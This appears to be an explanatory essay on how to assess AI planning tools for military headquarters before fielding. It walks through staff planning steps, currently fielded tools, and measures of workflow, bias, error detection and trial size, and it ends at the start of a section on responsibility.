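# Assessing how AI planning tools change military command decisions before they are fielded

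## Military staffs, planning and the AI tools now entering them

An AI planning tool is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse, draft, compare or critique plans for a military headquarters, but does not itself use force. Most current tools run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to produce and analyse language. Armed forces began giving these tools to headquarters in large numbers in 2025 and 2026. A pre-deployment assessment is a study of a tool together with its users and their organisation before they use it in operations. It has to begin with how a headquarters plans without such a tool.

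### Why commanders have staffs

A commander in a fast-moving operation needs to know what the enemy is doing, how much fuel is left, which roads will carry a tank and when the next order from above is due. No one person can keep track of all that, so a group of officers called the staff gathers information, prepares plans and coordinates work for the commander. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes the staff as a way of spreading a mental load, in which each section handles part of the information and turns it into a judgement the commander can use. Command and control (C2) refers to the people, procedures and technology through which a commander directs forces.

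The US Army's *ADP 5-0* (2012), a short statement of doctrine on running operations, makes the commander responsible for driving the operations process. The staff's job is to help the commander understand the situation, make decisions and carry them out.

Military staffs divide their work by subject and by time. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) describes three groups of staff officers. Coordinating staff officers each run a broad field such as intelligence, operations or logistics. Special staff officers provide technical expertise, such as engineering, and personal staff officers, including the lawyer and the chaplain, work directly for the commander. The division by time cuts across these groups. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), an Army paper on large-scale combat, describes three cells in a division headquarters. One controls the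 current fight, another prepares the next, and a plans cell works on what comes after that. The plans cell has nine posts and the cell for the next fight has five, in a headquarters that can have more than 580 posts. Both cells depend on specialists lent by other sections, but Harrell reports that these specialists often stay at their own desks.

The commander personally sets the purpose of the operation, gives the staff guidance on how to approach it and decides how much risk to accept. The commander also chooses among courses of action (COAs), which are candidate plans for carrying out the mission. The staff may recommend a COA, but only the commander can approve it, and the commander answers for the result.

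### One order, seven steps

The military decision-making process (MDMP) is the seven-step method US Army units use to turn a higher headquarters' order into their own. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, describes it as a systematic way for commanders and staffs to think critically and creatively about a problem, and adds that it works only with an involved commander and a practised staff. The Army moved the steps into a dedicated planning manual in 2022 (*New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*), but they are much older. The same seven appear on the cover of an earlier Army manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*.

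In a hypothetical example of these steps, a division tells one of its brigades, a formation of several thousand soldiers, to hold a river crossing for two days while other units use it.

Planning starts when the brigade receives its mission. The executive officer, who runs the brigade staff, calls the sections together, and the commander gives initial guidance and allocates the available time. Under an Army rule of thumb, a headquarters uses a third of that time and leaves two thirds to the units below, so the brigade quickly sends its battalions a warning order, a short notice of what is coming. The division's order may be very long, since the 2014 manual has sample formats for 21 annexes, from intelligence and fires to public affairs. A current LLM could summarise such an order, list its timings and draft the warning order.

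In the next step, mission analysis, the staff works out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks. The division's order states one task, to hold the crossing. This implies others, such as keeping traffic moving on both banks, hiding the spare bridging and clearing a broken-down vehicle off the bridge within minutes. There may be a limit (no withdrawal without the division's permission) and an assumption (the river will not rise). Meanwhile, intelligence officers study the ground and weather and set out what the enemy could do.

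The staff then states the problem and the mission for the commander to approve or change. Barton (2025), in *MDMP & Risk*, recalls two commanders who berated their staffs over a problem statement that the junior officers had treated as a formality. According to Barton, the commanders understood that the whole process is mainly a way to reduce risk.

In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose using an LLM to interpret the higher headquarters' plan at this point, and other models to process images, video and speech for the intelligence picture. For the river crossing, a tool would easily find the written task. Its list of unwritten tasks is harder to check, because nothing in a list of nine tasks shows an officer that a tenth is missing.

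Each section also keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of its own field. The engineers' estimate, for example, would cover how many bridge sections are serviceable and how long a repair takes. Richards and Arrington call the running estimate the basic unit of staff work and would introduce AI there first, because software can search many reports and revise the assessment as new ones arrive.

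In COA development, the staff drafts candidate plans. The brigade could put most of its strength on the far bank to keep enemy artillery observers away from the bridges. It could also defend from the near bank with a strong reserve and accept that the enemy may reach the water. An LLM can write up either plan in minutes, with units matched to tasks, and then produce as many variants as anyone asks for.

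COA analysis tests the candidate plans in a war game. One officer plays the enemy, and the staff goes through each plan move by move, with an enemy reaction to every action and a reply to every reaction. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, in *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 1*, asks readers to imagine a division that has just lost half its bridging in the middle of a crossing. A brigade staff that has played through such a loss already knows which units should cross the remaining bridge first and doesn't have to work it out under fire.

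Staffs also skip war-gaming. Harrell writes that Army trainers see division plans go from COA development to targeting with no analysis in between. Some of the newest tools address this gap with AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps towards a goal. According to a contract announcement quoted by MeriTalk, the agents in Thunderforge, a Pentagon planning project, are to "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios". In a description from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, carried by beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, several agents also examine a war plan from the standpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses that the human planners have neglected.

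In COA comparison, staffs often compare the remaining plans using a decision matrix, a table that scores each plan against weighted criteria such as speed, expected losses and simplicity. The weights are a matter of judgement and are easy to get wrong. In 2016 the Army issued a change to its own manual to correct errors in how to weight the criteria. An LLM can fill in the scores and write out the advantages and disadvantages of each plan. If it also fills in the weights, the matrix trades speed against expected losses at a rate that no officer has set.

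In COA approval, the commander may pick one plan, combine two or send the staff back to work. In orders production, the staff turns the choice into an order with annexes, sends it out and hands it over to the people who will run the fight. An LLM is an obvious fit for drafting the order and for checking that the engineers' annex and the traffic plan give the same time for opening the bridge. It is a less obvious fit for the handover. Harrell finds that the handover often amounts to files dropped in a folder, and recommends a face-to-face briefing because a team new to the plan asks questions that its makers no longer ask.

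After the order goes out, the brigade's staff keeps planning, repeating the steps for each new phase of the fight in shorter form or in smaller groups. Harrell estimates that a properly manned division plans cell needs about two days for the full sequence.

Headquarters that command forces from more than one service use the joint planning process. Its seven steps closely match the Army's, but the scale and the participants differ. A regional command such as US Indo-Pacific Command may plan a campaign over months or years, often before any order exists, in consultation with political leaders and allies. Its staff must decide which forces go to the region and in what order ships and aircraft will carry them. The early steps matter more for a joint staff because it often helps define its task, rather than receiving it from above as the brigade at the river does.

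### The tools in service by late 2026

General-purpose chat tools have spread furthest. In December 2025, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense) opened GenAI.mil, a secure website with a version of Google's LLM, Gemini. The site passed one million users in two months, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Fortune (2026) reported that it had 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026, in a workforce of about 3 million.

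On 31 August the department added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot. The Department of War describes it as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work and lists planning first among its uses. A wartime order to hold a real crossing would normally be classified, so the brigade could use ChatGPT Mil to prepare an exercise or a training plan, but not that battle. The user figures cover everyone from clerks to generals, and no one has published how many users plan operations.

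Agent Network reaches further into C2. The Department of War's June 2026 release announcing it, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Three regional commands, for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, are partners in the project. According to the release, the agents do not select or strike targets on their own, and commanders remain in charge of every decision. MeriTalk reports that the agents are to support operational planning as well as targeting, under human supervision. The department promises rigorous testing and operational evaluation "throughout development and fielding", so some testing will take place when headquarters already have the tool. The office that leads the project became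 the Super Intelligence Office in November, and its existing programmes continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

Thunderforge is the project closest to the seven steps. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, chose Scale AI to lead it in March 2025, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. The Pacific and European commands were to be its first users. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* says the project is meant to automate staff processes, help draft plans and run AI wargames of alternative COAs, and that its LLMs would mainly extract key details from masses of reports and write drafts for staff officers to review. Pacific planners tried parts of it in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. By autumn 2026 Scale AI was advertising results from both commands, including a claim about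 planning speed in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*.

NATO's main system is Maven Smart System, made by the American software firm Palantir. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (NATO, 2025) introduced it as the alliance's first AI-enabled warfighting C2 system. It connects the separate C2 systems of NATO headquarters and can run LLMs from different suppliers, such as Mistral of France and Meta of the United States. In March 2026 a NATO admiral told Janes (2026) that the alliance was putting it into all its operational headquarters. In August, NATO (2026) announced that the system had reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June, after a year of tests that included several exercises, and that it was cleared for the alliance's classified network. "Technical" here means that the software meets its requirements; installation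 in the subordinate headquarters is still going on.

American forces have already used their own Maven in war. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's LLM, through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Park and colleagues describe Claude's work in Maven as analysing intelligence and prioritising possible targets, which is narrower than drafting a whole plan.

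Most of these accounts come from the departments and companies that field the tools. They are good evidence that the tools exist and that headquarters have them, but they provide little evidence of what staffs do differently as a result. Park and colleagues, from South Korea's defence ministry and research bodies, found few public evaluations of systems that automate course-of-action planning from end to end.

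### Output, decisions and organisation

In human-machine teaming, people and AI share a task and affect each other's work. Officials use the word "team" freely. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, quotes Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's message to the whole workforce that AI "should be your teammate". Software cannot answer for its share of the work as a human teammate can, but the word fits in that officer and software influence each other. An officer's question shapes the software's draft, which then affects what the officer thinks of next.

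Two forms of that influence recur in the research. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, an engineer might see the river rising all morning and still approve a draft that assumes a steady level. Anchoring is the influence of the first proposal seen on all later judgement, and it can occur even when the draft contains no errors. If the tool's first COA defends the far bank, the officers may spend the afternoon improving that defence and never seriously consider defending the near bank.

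An evaluator can ask whether a tool's output is good and whether people decide better with the tool than without it, and a good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the other. A panel of experienced officers can judge most of the output's quality from the printed result, including whether the tool found every task in the division's order and whether its plan would work on that ground. Testing whether decisions improve requires officers to use the tool, because a good draft can make its readers careless and a poor one can start a useful argument. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asks commanders to consider the human-machine team as a single system, with its own capabilities and limits in a given setting.

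Pre-deployment assessment of command decisions has to establish whether the organisation now decides differently, and neither scoring the tool's output nor testing officers individually will show this. Suppose that the brigade's tool drafts three sound courses of action (COAs) in ten minutes and that officers, tested one at a time, catch most of its mistakes. The engineer, who used to be in the room while the COAs were developed, now receives a finished draft and comments on the bridging paragraph. The war game is shorter because the draft includes a list of enemy reactions. The commander has the plan four hours sooner and can give that time to the battalions for rehearsal or ask for a fourth COA. But the plan assumes that the river will not rise, and when it does, nobody remembers having made that assumption.

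M.L.R. Smith, in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), warns that questions about speed and automation can hide changes of this kind, since AI can also affect how people question assumptions and generate alternatives. Richards and Arrington want some of these changes. They would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and leave largely intact the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. They acknowledge that a small staff has less backup when the network fails or a section chief is lost, and they want the Pentagon to try the idea in one chosen headquarters first.

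Staff planning without the tool also has flaws. Observers of several exercises for the U.S. Army found that staff processes often failed to produce the information commanders needed for their decisions. *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)* (Scott, 2024) describes battalions so short of experience that one officer plans the operation, focusing mostly on movement, with only loose contributions from everyone else. A tool that got such a battalion to war-game its plan at all could help even if its criticisms were mediocre. A fair assessment would compare a staff using the tool with the same staff as it works today, including the steps it skips.

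## What to measure in a staff's workflow and debate

When evaluators compare a staff using an AI tool with the same staff as it works today, what they should record depends partly on what the tool should change in the headquarters. Even advocates of these tools disagree about that.

### Smaller staffs and useful friction

The division of Western staffs into sections by subject has roots in Napoleon's time. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that this arrangement is too slow for a war against China. It proposes smaller staffs built around AI agents and sketches three designs.

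The Networked Staff keeps the staff sections but makes them smaller. Each section works through its own agent, and officers review the agents' output before it reaches the commander. In the Relational Staff, clusters of agents each run a whole planning cycle within seconds, and a person called a switcher, probably the commander, chooses between the results. The Adaptive Staff has no sections. A small group of officers guides agents through planning, execution and assessment, and the agents keep revising the plan as reports arrive.

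Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that each design could fail. The Networked Staff breaks down if the links between its agents do. The Relational Staff depends on a switcher with enough experience to ask the right questions, and an enemy could target the few people who qualify. In the Adaptive Staff, officers may have more options than they can assess, and a commander may be unable to trace how a recommendation arose.

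Their evidence for choosing among the designs is weak. They had three LLMs, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, rate each design against three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a missile and air strike, and a landing. The Adaptive Staff averaged 4.39, the Relational Staff 3.90 and the Networked Staff 3.59, a statistically significant difference. But no staff of any design planned anything, so the scores are only LLMs' opinions of written descriptions, and the significance test shows only that those opinions differed consistently. The averages also leave out the existing kind of staff. CSIS's summary, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, discloses that the Pentagon's AI office supported the study and that Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, the company leading Thunderforge.

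Jensen and Strohmeyer call for better evidence from repeated wargames that test rival staff designs on the same scenarios, with evaluators from outside the armed services and yearly reports to Congress. In The Conversation's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), Jensen adds that these staffs need stress tests under cyber and electronic attack.

Richards and Arrington's proposal for one pilot headquarters is more cautious. They argue partly that a smaller headquarters is harder for an enemy to find because it emits fewer signals and disperses more easily. An article in Military Strategy Magazine also gives survival as a reason to spread command posts out.

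A pilot would also guard against the familiar practice of cutting headquarters by an arbitrary percentage. War on the Rocks' *The Next Task Force Smith* reports that Congress demanded a 25 per cent saving in headquarters funding in its defence act for 2016. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had announced a 15 per cent staff cut on 10 September 2001 and quietly dropped it days later. According to the article, the effects of still earlier cuts were showing in the first campaigns that followed. An AI tool makes the next such cut easy to justify, and a pilot could show which posts the tool really replaces.

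Sceptics fear that staffs will lose judgement if AI tools remove the friction from their work. Staff work involves a lot of waiting, chasing, arguing and redoing, and officers come to understand the problem through some of that effort. *Using an integrated methods approach to analyse the emergent properties* (Walker, Stanton and colleagues, 2009), a study of a British headquarters on exercise, offers some evidence for this. It found that the process of planning was often as important as the plan, because much of the teamwork went into working out what was going on. Jensen and Strohmeyer concede a related point, that early in a blockade human discretion could keep a local incident from escalating, as the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders did in the Cuban missile crisis.

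The two camps agree more than they seem to. Few people would defend making a staff wait two hours for a spreadsheet, since nobody learns anything from the wait. The camps disagree about work that looks clerical but may not be. Richards and Arrington's plan works only if an officer who no longer writes the running estimate still understands it well enough to argue from it. In the brigade at the river crossing, an engineer who counts the bridge sections in person knows that two of them came back from repair yesterday, while one who reads a count of twelve may not. An evaluator can test the engineer's understanding by taking the estimate away and asking how long the bridge would last.

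Little may have changed in how the staff works. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, writes that nobody at the Pentagon would notice a revolution in the automation of white-collar work. An assessment therefore has to establish how the staff actually works, with and without the tool, before it explains any difference in the plans.

### Timing the work

Defence researchers were measuring how well headquarters worked long before LLMs existed. In the early 1980s, two American defence agencies wanted to know how small a major headquarters could be and still survive a nuclear attack and do its job. Buettner (1985) recounts in *A Headquarters Effectiveness Assessment Tool (HEAT) Evaluation of Headquarters Military Airlift Command* that they first needed a way to tell an effective headquarters from an ineffective one, so they commissioned HEAT, a method for teams of observers.

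HEAT treats a headquarters as a control system that monitors its surroundings, forms an understanding of them, develops alternatives, predicts their results, decides and issues directions. The full method has 141 measures, but Buettner counts only two as true measures of effectiveness. One is the share of a plan's intended life during which it was not in force. The other is how often the headquarters' control was excellent, adequate or inadequate. Most of the other measures help diagnose the causes of those results. HEAT does not directly measure the quality of decisions. Buettner also stresses that a headquarters needs to be timely, which is different from being fast.

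The US Army adapted HEAT for its own divisions. *The Army Command and Control Evaluation System (ACCES)* (Halpin, 1996) describes 56 main measures, several of which would need little change to assess an AI tool. Planning cycle time runs from when someone realises the plan must change to when the new order goes out. Plan duration is the time from then until that order is completed or substantially changed. Observers also count the people and staff sections that help analyse courses of action, and time how long one section waits for another's comments.

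Halpin reports planning cycle times for 125 orders across nine division exercises. In 34 cases the order went out at once, and the median planning time for the rest was 2.3 hours. Plans then lasted a median of 4.9 hours.

One of those exercises shows why an evaluator should not judge speed on its own. The division issued 33 changes to its orders, so it would look agile on a chart of orders per day, but its planners were hurrying to replace failed plans. They used whatever information about their own forces was nearest to hand, and the new plans failed partly for that reason.

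Plan duration exposes the problem, but plans last longer in a quiet defence than in an attack, and a commander can stretch the figure by sticking to a bad plan. Halpin's median cycle time has a subtler flaw, because it leaves out orders issued immediately. If a tool made the quicker planning cycles instant, they would drop out of the calculation, and the median would rise even though the headquarters had become faster.

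To assess an AI tool, an evaluator would record when each planning step starts and finishes and how many hours each officer spends on it. Time saved in drafting can be lost again if the staff has to check the draft or a battalion has to ask what the order means. If the brigade finishes its plan four hours early but the battalions receive it at the usual time, they have no extra time to prepare. Halpin's system measures this as the lead time subordinate units get before they must act. A staff that knows it is being timed can also skip the war game, so the record should show a skipped step as missing, not as taking zero time.

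Measuring all this takes many people. ACCES needed 16 to 20 observers for a division exercise, who trained for two days beforehand and sorted their notes for two days afterwards. Most of the figures were not ready until several days after the exercise. Logs from chat and planning software could now supply many of the times, but they would not record the argument at the map table. The preparation can also fail, as it did when Halpin's team tried to use ACCES in a test of an intelligence system. The testers kept changing the exercise in its last weeks, and the observers collected nothing useful.

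### Who consults whom, and which tasks disappear

Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) combines seven established methods from ergonomics, the study of people at work, to map the working relationships in a headquarters. Walker and colleagues used it during training at Warminster to study a British battlegroup headquarters, which commands a force of roughly battalion size. They recorded and transcribed what people said, interviewed key staff about their decisions and drew three kinds of network.

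The task network shows which jobs depend on which. The social network shows who communicates with whom and how. The knowledge network links the things people need to know, such as the terrain or the enemy's intentions, to related facts. Walker and colleagues identified 18 key pieces of information and marked the planning stages in which each was active. "Uncertainty" was active in only two of the six stages.

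Two measures summarise the social network. Centrality shows how well connected each participant is, and the main planning staff scored highest at 1.33, ahead of the commander and chief of staff at 1.11 each. Density is the share of possible links that people use. It was 0.31 overall, but 0.03 when the commander gave a briefing, 0.13 when officers worked separately and 0.20 when they reviewed the plan together. A tool that replaced review meetings with individual reading would therefore change the pattern of the whole network.

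An evaluator who maps communication within a staff must decide whether to count the tool as a member of the network. Suppose a staff has five sections, which make ten possible pairs. Before the tool arrives, six of the pairs talk, so the network's density, the share of possible links in use, is 0.6. Afterwards every section consults the tool and only three pairs talk. If only the sections count, density has halved to 0.3. If the tool counts as a sixth member, the staff uses eight of 15 possible links, and density is 0.53. By the second measure, little has changed. Walker and colleagues counted maps and other planning materials as a member of their network, so there is a precedent for including software, but an honest report would give both figures. Message counts need similar care, because a chief of staff can quickly raise density by copying every section into every message.

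More communication links within a staff don't always improve its performance. *An Investigation of the Impact of Headquarters Structures* (Owens and Brown, 1984) describes an experiment in which military officers fought a simulated naval campaign under different command structures. In a star structure, everyone communicates through one central point, while in a fully connected structure, everyone can communicate directly with everyone else. Stars were generally faster, and fully connected teams were more often right when a decision called for creativity, but these differences could have been due to chance. The paper also reports a Soviet experiment in which a highly connected group of 20 could not solve a problem in four hours, while a star solved it in 35 minutes.

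When every section consults the same tool and uses it for drafting, the staff's communication moves towards a star-shaped network with the software at the centre. If the older pattern holds, such a staff would produce routine orders faster but handle unfamiliar problems somewhat less well. A trial should include both, since routine orders alone would favour the tool.

The task network also shows which tasks have disappeared. Some were not worth keeping, but an officer who copies bridging times from the engineers' annex into the traffic plan is also the person who notices when the two don't match. For each lost task, the evaluator should ask what mistakes it used to reveal and who would notice them now. A task can also disappear from the records while someone still does it. An intelligence officer who distrusts the tool may keep a private estimate in a notebook, so the staff does the work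 twice while its official workload falls.

### Treating the staff and the tool as one system

Asking whether the model is reliable makes sense for a tool that classifies objects or summarises reports. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, argues that this question is less useful once AI generates plans or recommends actions under uncertainty, and that evaluators must then judge the larger system of people and machine. AFCEA's *Army Seeks Solutions for Evaluating New Technologies* reports that the US Army wants to spread a new command system across the force from the 2027 fiscal year, and that its testers have never had to evaluate AI in a system of this kind.

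The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, has published a list of possible measures in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021). The list is divided into capability, interaction and performance. Capability covers what people and machine bring to the task, such as knowledge of the mission and clear roles. Interaction covers how they work together, including whether they share an accurate picture of the situation, where their attention goes, how work passes between them and whether one steps in when the other makes a mistake. Performance covers the decisions and results.

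Ordinary testing leaves out the interaction between the staff and the tool. Wojton and colleagues point out that either the person or the machine can perform badly in a mission that still succeeds. A test that records only the success would miss a weakness that might matter next time. If the tool puts a battalion on the wrong road and a tired operations officer happens to notice, the final plan is sound, but the staff still doesn't know how often it would catch such an error.

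Their running example is a drone, a robot and a medic looking for survivors in rubble, so an evaluator has to adapt the measures for a headquarters. Their definition of a teammate still applies well there. A teammate pursues the same goal, changes the situation and coordinates its actions with others, whereas a tool handles the inputs it receives. A chatbot that summarises an order on request is therefore a tool. Agent Network, which scans continuously and presents options to commanders, comes closer to a teammate because each alert gives an officer something to do. An evaluator in such a headquarters could usefully record how much of the day's work began with an alert and how much with an officer's own question.

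Evaluators should also measure how much officers trust the tool, and compare that trust with the tool's record on each kind of task. A high trust score on a questionnaire is a warning sign unless the tool is reliable enough to justify it. Officers may be right, for example, to rely on the tool for timings but doubt it on enemy intentions.

The assessment also has to cover what happens when the tool fails. The simplest test is to cut it off without warning in the middle of course-of-action development. The evaluator times how long the staff takes to issue its next usable order and asks officers to explain the current plan and its assumptions from memory. A staff that has never had the tool does the same work for comparison.

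Partial failure deserves a separate test because, unlike a blank screen, it may go unnoticed. For example, the feed from the river gauge might stop while the tool keeps planning with yesterday's level. Both tests overstate how well the staff copes if officers know the date and print everything the night before. They also overstate it in the tool's first month, when officers still remember how to work without the tool, so the evaluator should repeat both tests after six months.

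### Measuring options, objections and changes of mind

Workflow data can show that six officers spent an hour in a room with a plan. It cannot show whether anyone disagreed.

The traditional measure is the number of options a staff considered. HEAT gives a headquarters a higher score for more numerous and more varied alternatives, on the grounds that better decision processes tend to produce both. An LLM undermines this measure because it can generate alternatives with almost no effort. Staffs already often added a weak course of action to make their favourite look good, and an LLM can write one that reads very persuasively.

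Halpin's system, ACCES, separately counts the courses of action that the staff "seriously and carefully considered", which is closer to what an evaluator of AI tools needs. Two officers who do not know which staff used the tool could judge whether two plans differ in substance by comparing where the main effort goes, when it begins and what the reserve is for. Plans that differ only in wording would count as one. The evaluator could call an option seriously discussed if the staff talked through the enemy's reaction to it, its chance of success and the strength each side would have left, all of which ACCES checks for. A low count is not always a fault, because a commander with 20 minutes may be right to examine one good plan closely.

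An observer would record who raised each objection, what it was about, and whether the staff changed the plan, answered with a reason, put the matter off or moved on. The share of objections that led to a change or a reason is more informative than the total, because a tool that attaches ten standard risks to every plan can inflate the total. A fall in objections is also ambiguous, since officers may have less to object to or may have stopped reading. To tell these apart, the evaluator can give the staffs plans of the same known quality, some labelled as the tool's work and others as a colleague's.

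It helps to know who is objecting. If the logistics officer went from raising three problems a day to none after the tool arrived, the total for the whole staff may not show the change.

Evaluators can look for anchoring by measuring how far the approved plan departs from the first draft. They compare the main decisions, such as the mission, the boundaries, the schedule and which units go where, rather than the wording, because an officer can rewrite every sentence without changing the plan.

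A staff may make only small changes to a draft because the draft was good, so a better test is to give staffs different drafts for the same problem. In the river example, half of the staffs would begin with a draft that defends the far bank and half with an equally sound draft that defends the near bank. If most final plans defend the same bank as the draft they started from, the draft is determining the choice. Plans that converge on one bank regardless of the draft show that the staffs are making the choice themselves. The evaluator can also ask each officer to write down a preferred approach before seeing any draft, which shows whether the tool displaced the officers' own ideas. Being asked changes how officers behave, though, and may make the draft influence them less, so some staffs should not be asked.

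### Private facts and silent doubts

A staff exists partly because its members know different things. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus published an experiment on whether groups use such knowledge. Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose the strongest candidate. In other groups, some of that candidate's good points were divided among the members so that no one saw them all. The four members together still had all the information, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the strongest candidate. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

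Arithmetic explains part of the failure. Suppose each of four members has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows comes up 30 per cent of the time, while a fact that all four know comes up about 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), because it is missed only if everyone omits it. The discussion therefore tends to go over what everyone already knew.

An evaluator could build a hidden profile into the river-crossing scenario. The shared documents favour defending the near bank. But the engineer knows that the near bank will flood, the intelligence officer knows that the enemy has registered its guns on it, and the logistics officer knows that there is enough fuel to keep a battalion on the far bank. Together, these facts favour the far bank. The observer records which private facts come up, whether anyone uses them and which plan the staff chooses.

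A tool could improve or worsen the result. If it drafts from the shared documents, its plan shows everyone the shared facts, but the engineer's fact still depends on the engineer speaking up, perhaps in a shorter meeting. If all three officers have entered their facts into running estimates that the tool can search, it may assemble the full picture before the meeting starts, which would be a real advantage over an unaided staff. A fair test should put some facts in the system and leave others known only to individual officers, as happens in real headquarters. It should give more credit for using a fact than for mentioning it, because officers who guess the purpose of the test will recite everything they know. The scenario also loses its value once future participants hear about it from other officers.

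Groupthink can also keep a group from using what its members know. Irving Janis, the psychologist who developed the theory in the 1970s, argued that a close-knit group under pressure can come to value agreement over a realistic look at the alternatives. This is more likely when the group is cut off from outsiders and its leader states a preference early. Members then keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and push dissenters to conform.

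A headquarters in the field already has several of these features, and an AI draft can add another. If the draft appears before anyone has spoken, it may influence the staff as a leader's early preference would, especially if the commander circulates it. Several AI agents that endorse the same plan can also look like independent advisers even when they run on one model and share its blind spots. On the other hand, software can list an objection that a captain would hesitate to put to a colonel for fear of hurting their own career. Walker and colleagues name rank as a possible drawback of face-to-face planning.

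Janis built his theory of groupthink mainly on histories of policy disasters, and laboratory tests have given it mixed support, so it is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as a prediction. The most practical measure is the gap between the doubts officers hold privately and those they voice. Before the meeting, each officer writes down the plan's weakest point and a rough chance of success. The observer then notes which of these doubts anyone voices. The discussion will have resolved some of the unspoken doubts, so the evaluator should ask about them afterwards.

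### Planted errors

An evaluator can plant errors in a draft plan to know in advance what the staff should find. The draft might put a battalion in two places at once, schedule a bridge to open an hour after the first vehicles reach it, or include an assumption about the river that the weather report contradicts. Staffs with and without the tool receive plans containing the same errors, and the observer counts how many each staff finds before the order goes out. The evaluator must remove any errors the staff missed before anyone acts on the plan.

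The result of a test with planted errors can depend on which errors the evaluator chooses. A staff may catch nine spelling mistakes and miss a flooded riverbank, so the planted errors should resemble those the tool makes in practice, and the evaluator should count the dangerous ones separately. Officers who know that errors have been planted will search harder than they would late at night, several days into an operation. A staff can also score perfectly by questioning every line, so the evaluator has to count false alarms and the time spent on them.

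### How many staffs a trial needs

Planted errors produce neat percentages that are easy to overinterpret. In a hypothetical trial, eight staffs with AI and eight without each review a plan containing ten planted errors, so each group has 80 chances to catch an error. The staffs without AI catch 80 per cent of the errors, and those with AI catch 50 per cent.

Those 80 chances are not 80 independent pieces of evidence. The ten results from one staff share a chief of staff, a level of training and a night's sleep, so they tend to resemble one another. Statisticians express the resemblance as a within-staff correlation, here 0.2. They then calculate a design effect, the factor by which the resemblance shrinks the evidence. It equals 1 plus the correlation times one less than the number of errors per staff:

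1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

Dividing 80 by 2.8 gives an effective sample of about 29 in each group. The standard error, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move the difference between the groups, is the square root of (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 29, or about 0.12. The observed difference of 0.30 is 2.5 times the standard error. This ratio is called z, and researchers conventionally treat a value above about 2 as evidence that a difference is not due to chance alone.

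With two staffs in each group and the same percentages, z falls to 1.25. If the tool made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

| Staffs per group | Errors reviewed per group | Effective sample per group | Standard error | z | z if the evaluator ignores the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 7 | 0.24 | 1.25 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 40 | 14 | 0.17 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
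| 8 | 80 | 29 | 0.12 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 16 | 160 | 57 | 0.08 | 3.5 | 5.9 |

The last column shows how a small trial can mislead. An evaluator who treats every error as independent would report a significant result from two staffs per side. Planting more errors barely helps, because at this correlation one staff can never provide more information than five independent observations. With 100 errors in each plan, two staffs per side would still give a z of only about 1.45. Even a trial with eight staffs per side would miss a real difference this large roughly a third of the time.

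Many trials compare one staff that has the tool with one that doesn't. Such a trial cannot separate the tool's effect from differences between the staffs, since the staff with the better operations officer may win whatever software it uses. It also cannot estimate the correlation between results from the same staff, so there is no sound way to calculate the uncertainty. It can still show that something is possible. If a competent staff approves a plan with a flooded assembly area, the evaluator has found a failure worth fixing but doesn't know how often it will happen.

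Even a modest number of trials can take a lot of work. Owens and Brown's experiment had 18 trials of three hours each, which took almost 1,300 hours of work in total and produced no statistically significant result.

One way to need fewer officers is to have every staff plan one operation with the tool and a comparable one without it, with half of the staffs starting each way. Comparing each staff with itself removes the effect of lasting differences in skill. But officers learn from the first round, and a staff that has just seen the tool miss a flood warning will check the river the next time. Another way is to test many cells of three or four officers, which are easier to find than whole headquarters. But a cell that small cannot show how the sections of a headquarters, such as engineers and planners, interact.

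Armies could also combine results from the exercises they already run. Halpin's observers covered 17 division exercises. He argued for judging a new system against a stable record of how units performed with the old one. His team kept improving its measures and its training of observers, which made results harder to compare across years. Ten exercises were similar enough to go into one database.

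## Who answers for a plan that AI helped to write

A large enough trial can show how often a staff using an AI tool misses errors. When such an error reaches a battalion, someone has to answer for it, and the staff has to find out how it got into the order. Before the tool is fielded, an assessor can check whether the headquarters could still establish who answers for an error and trace its source.

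### Responsibility on paper and in practice

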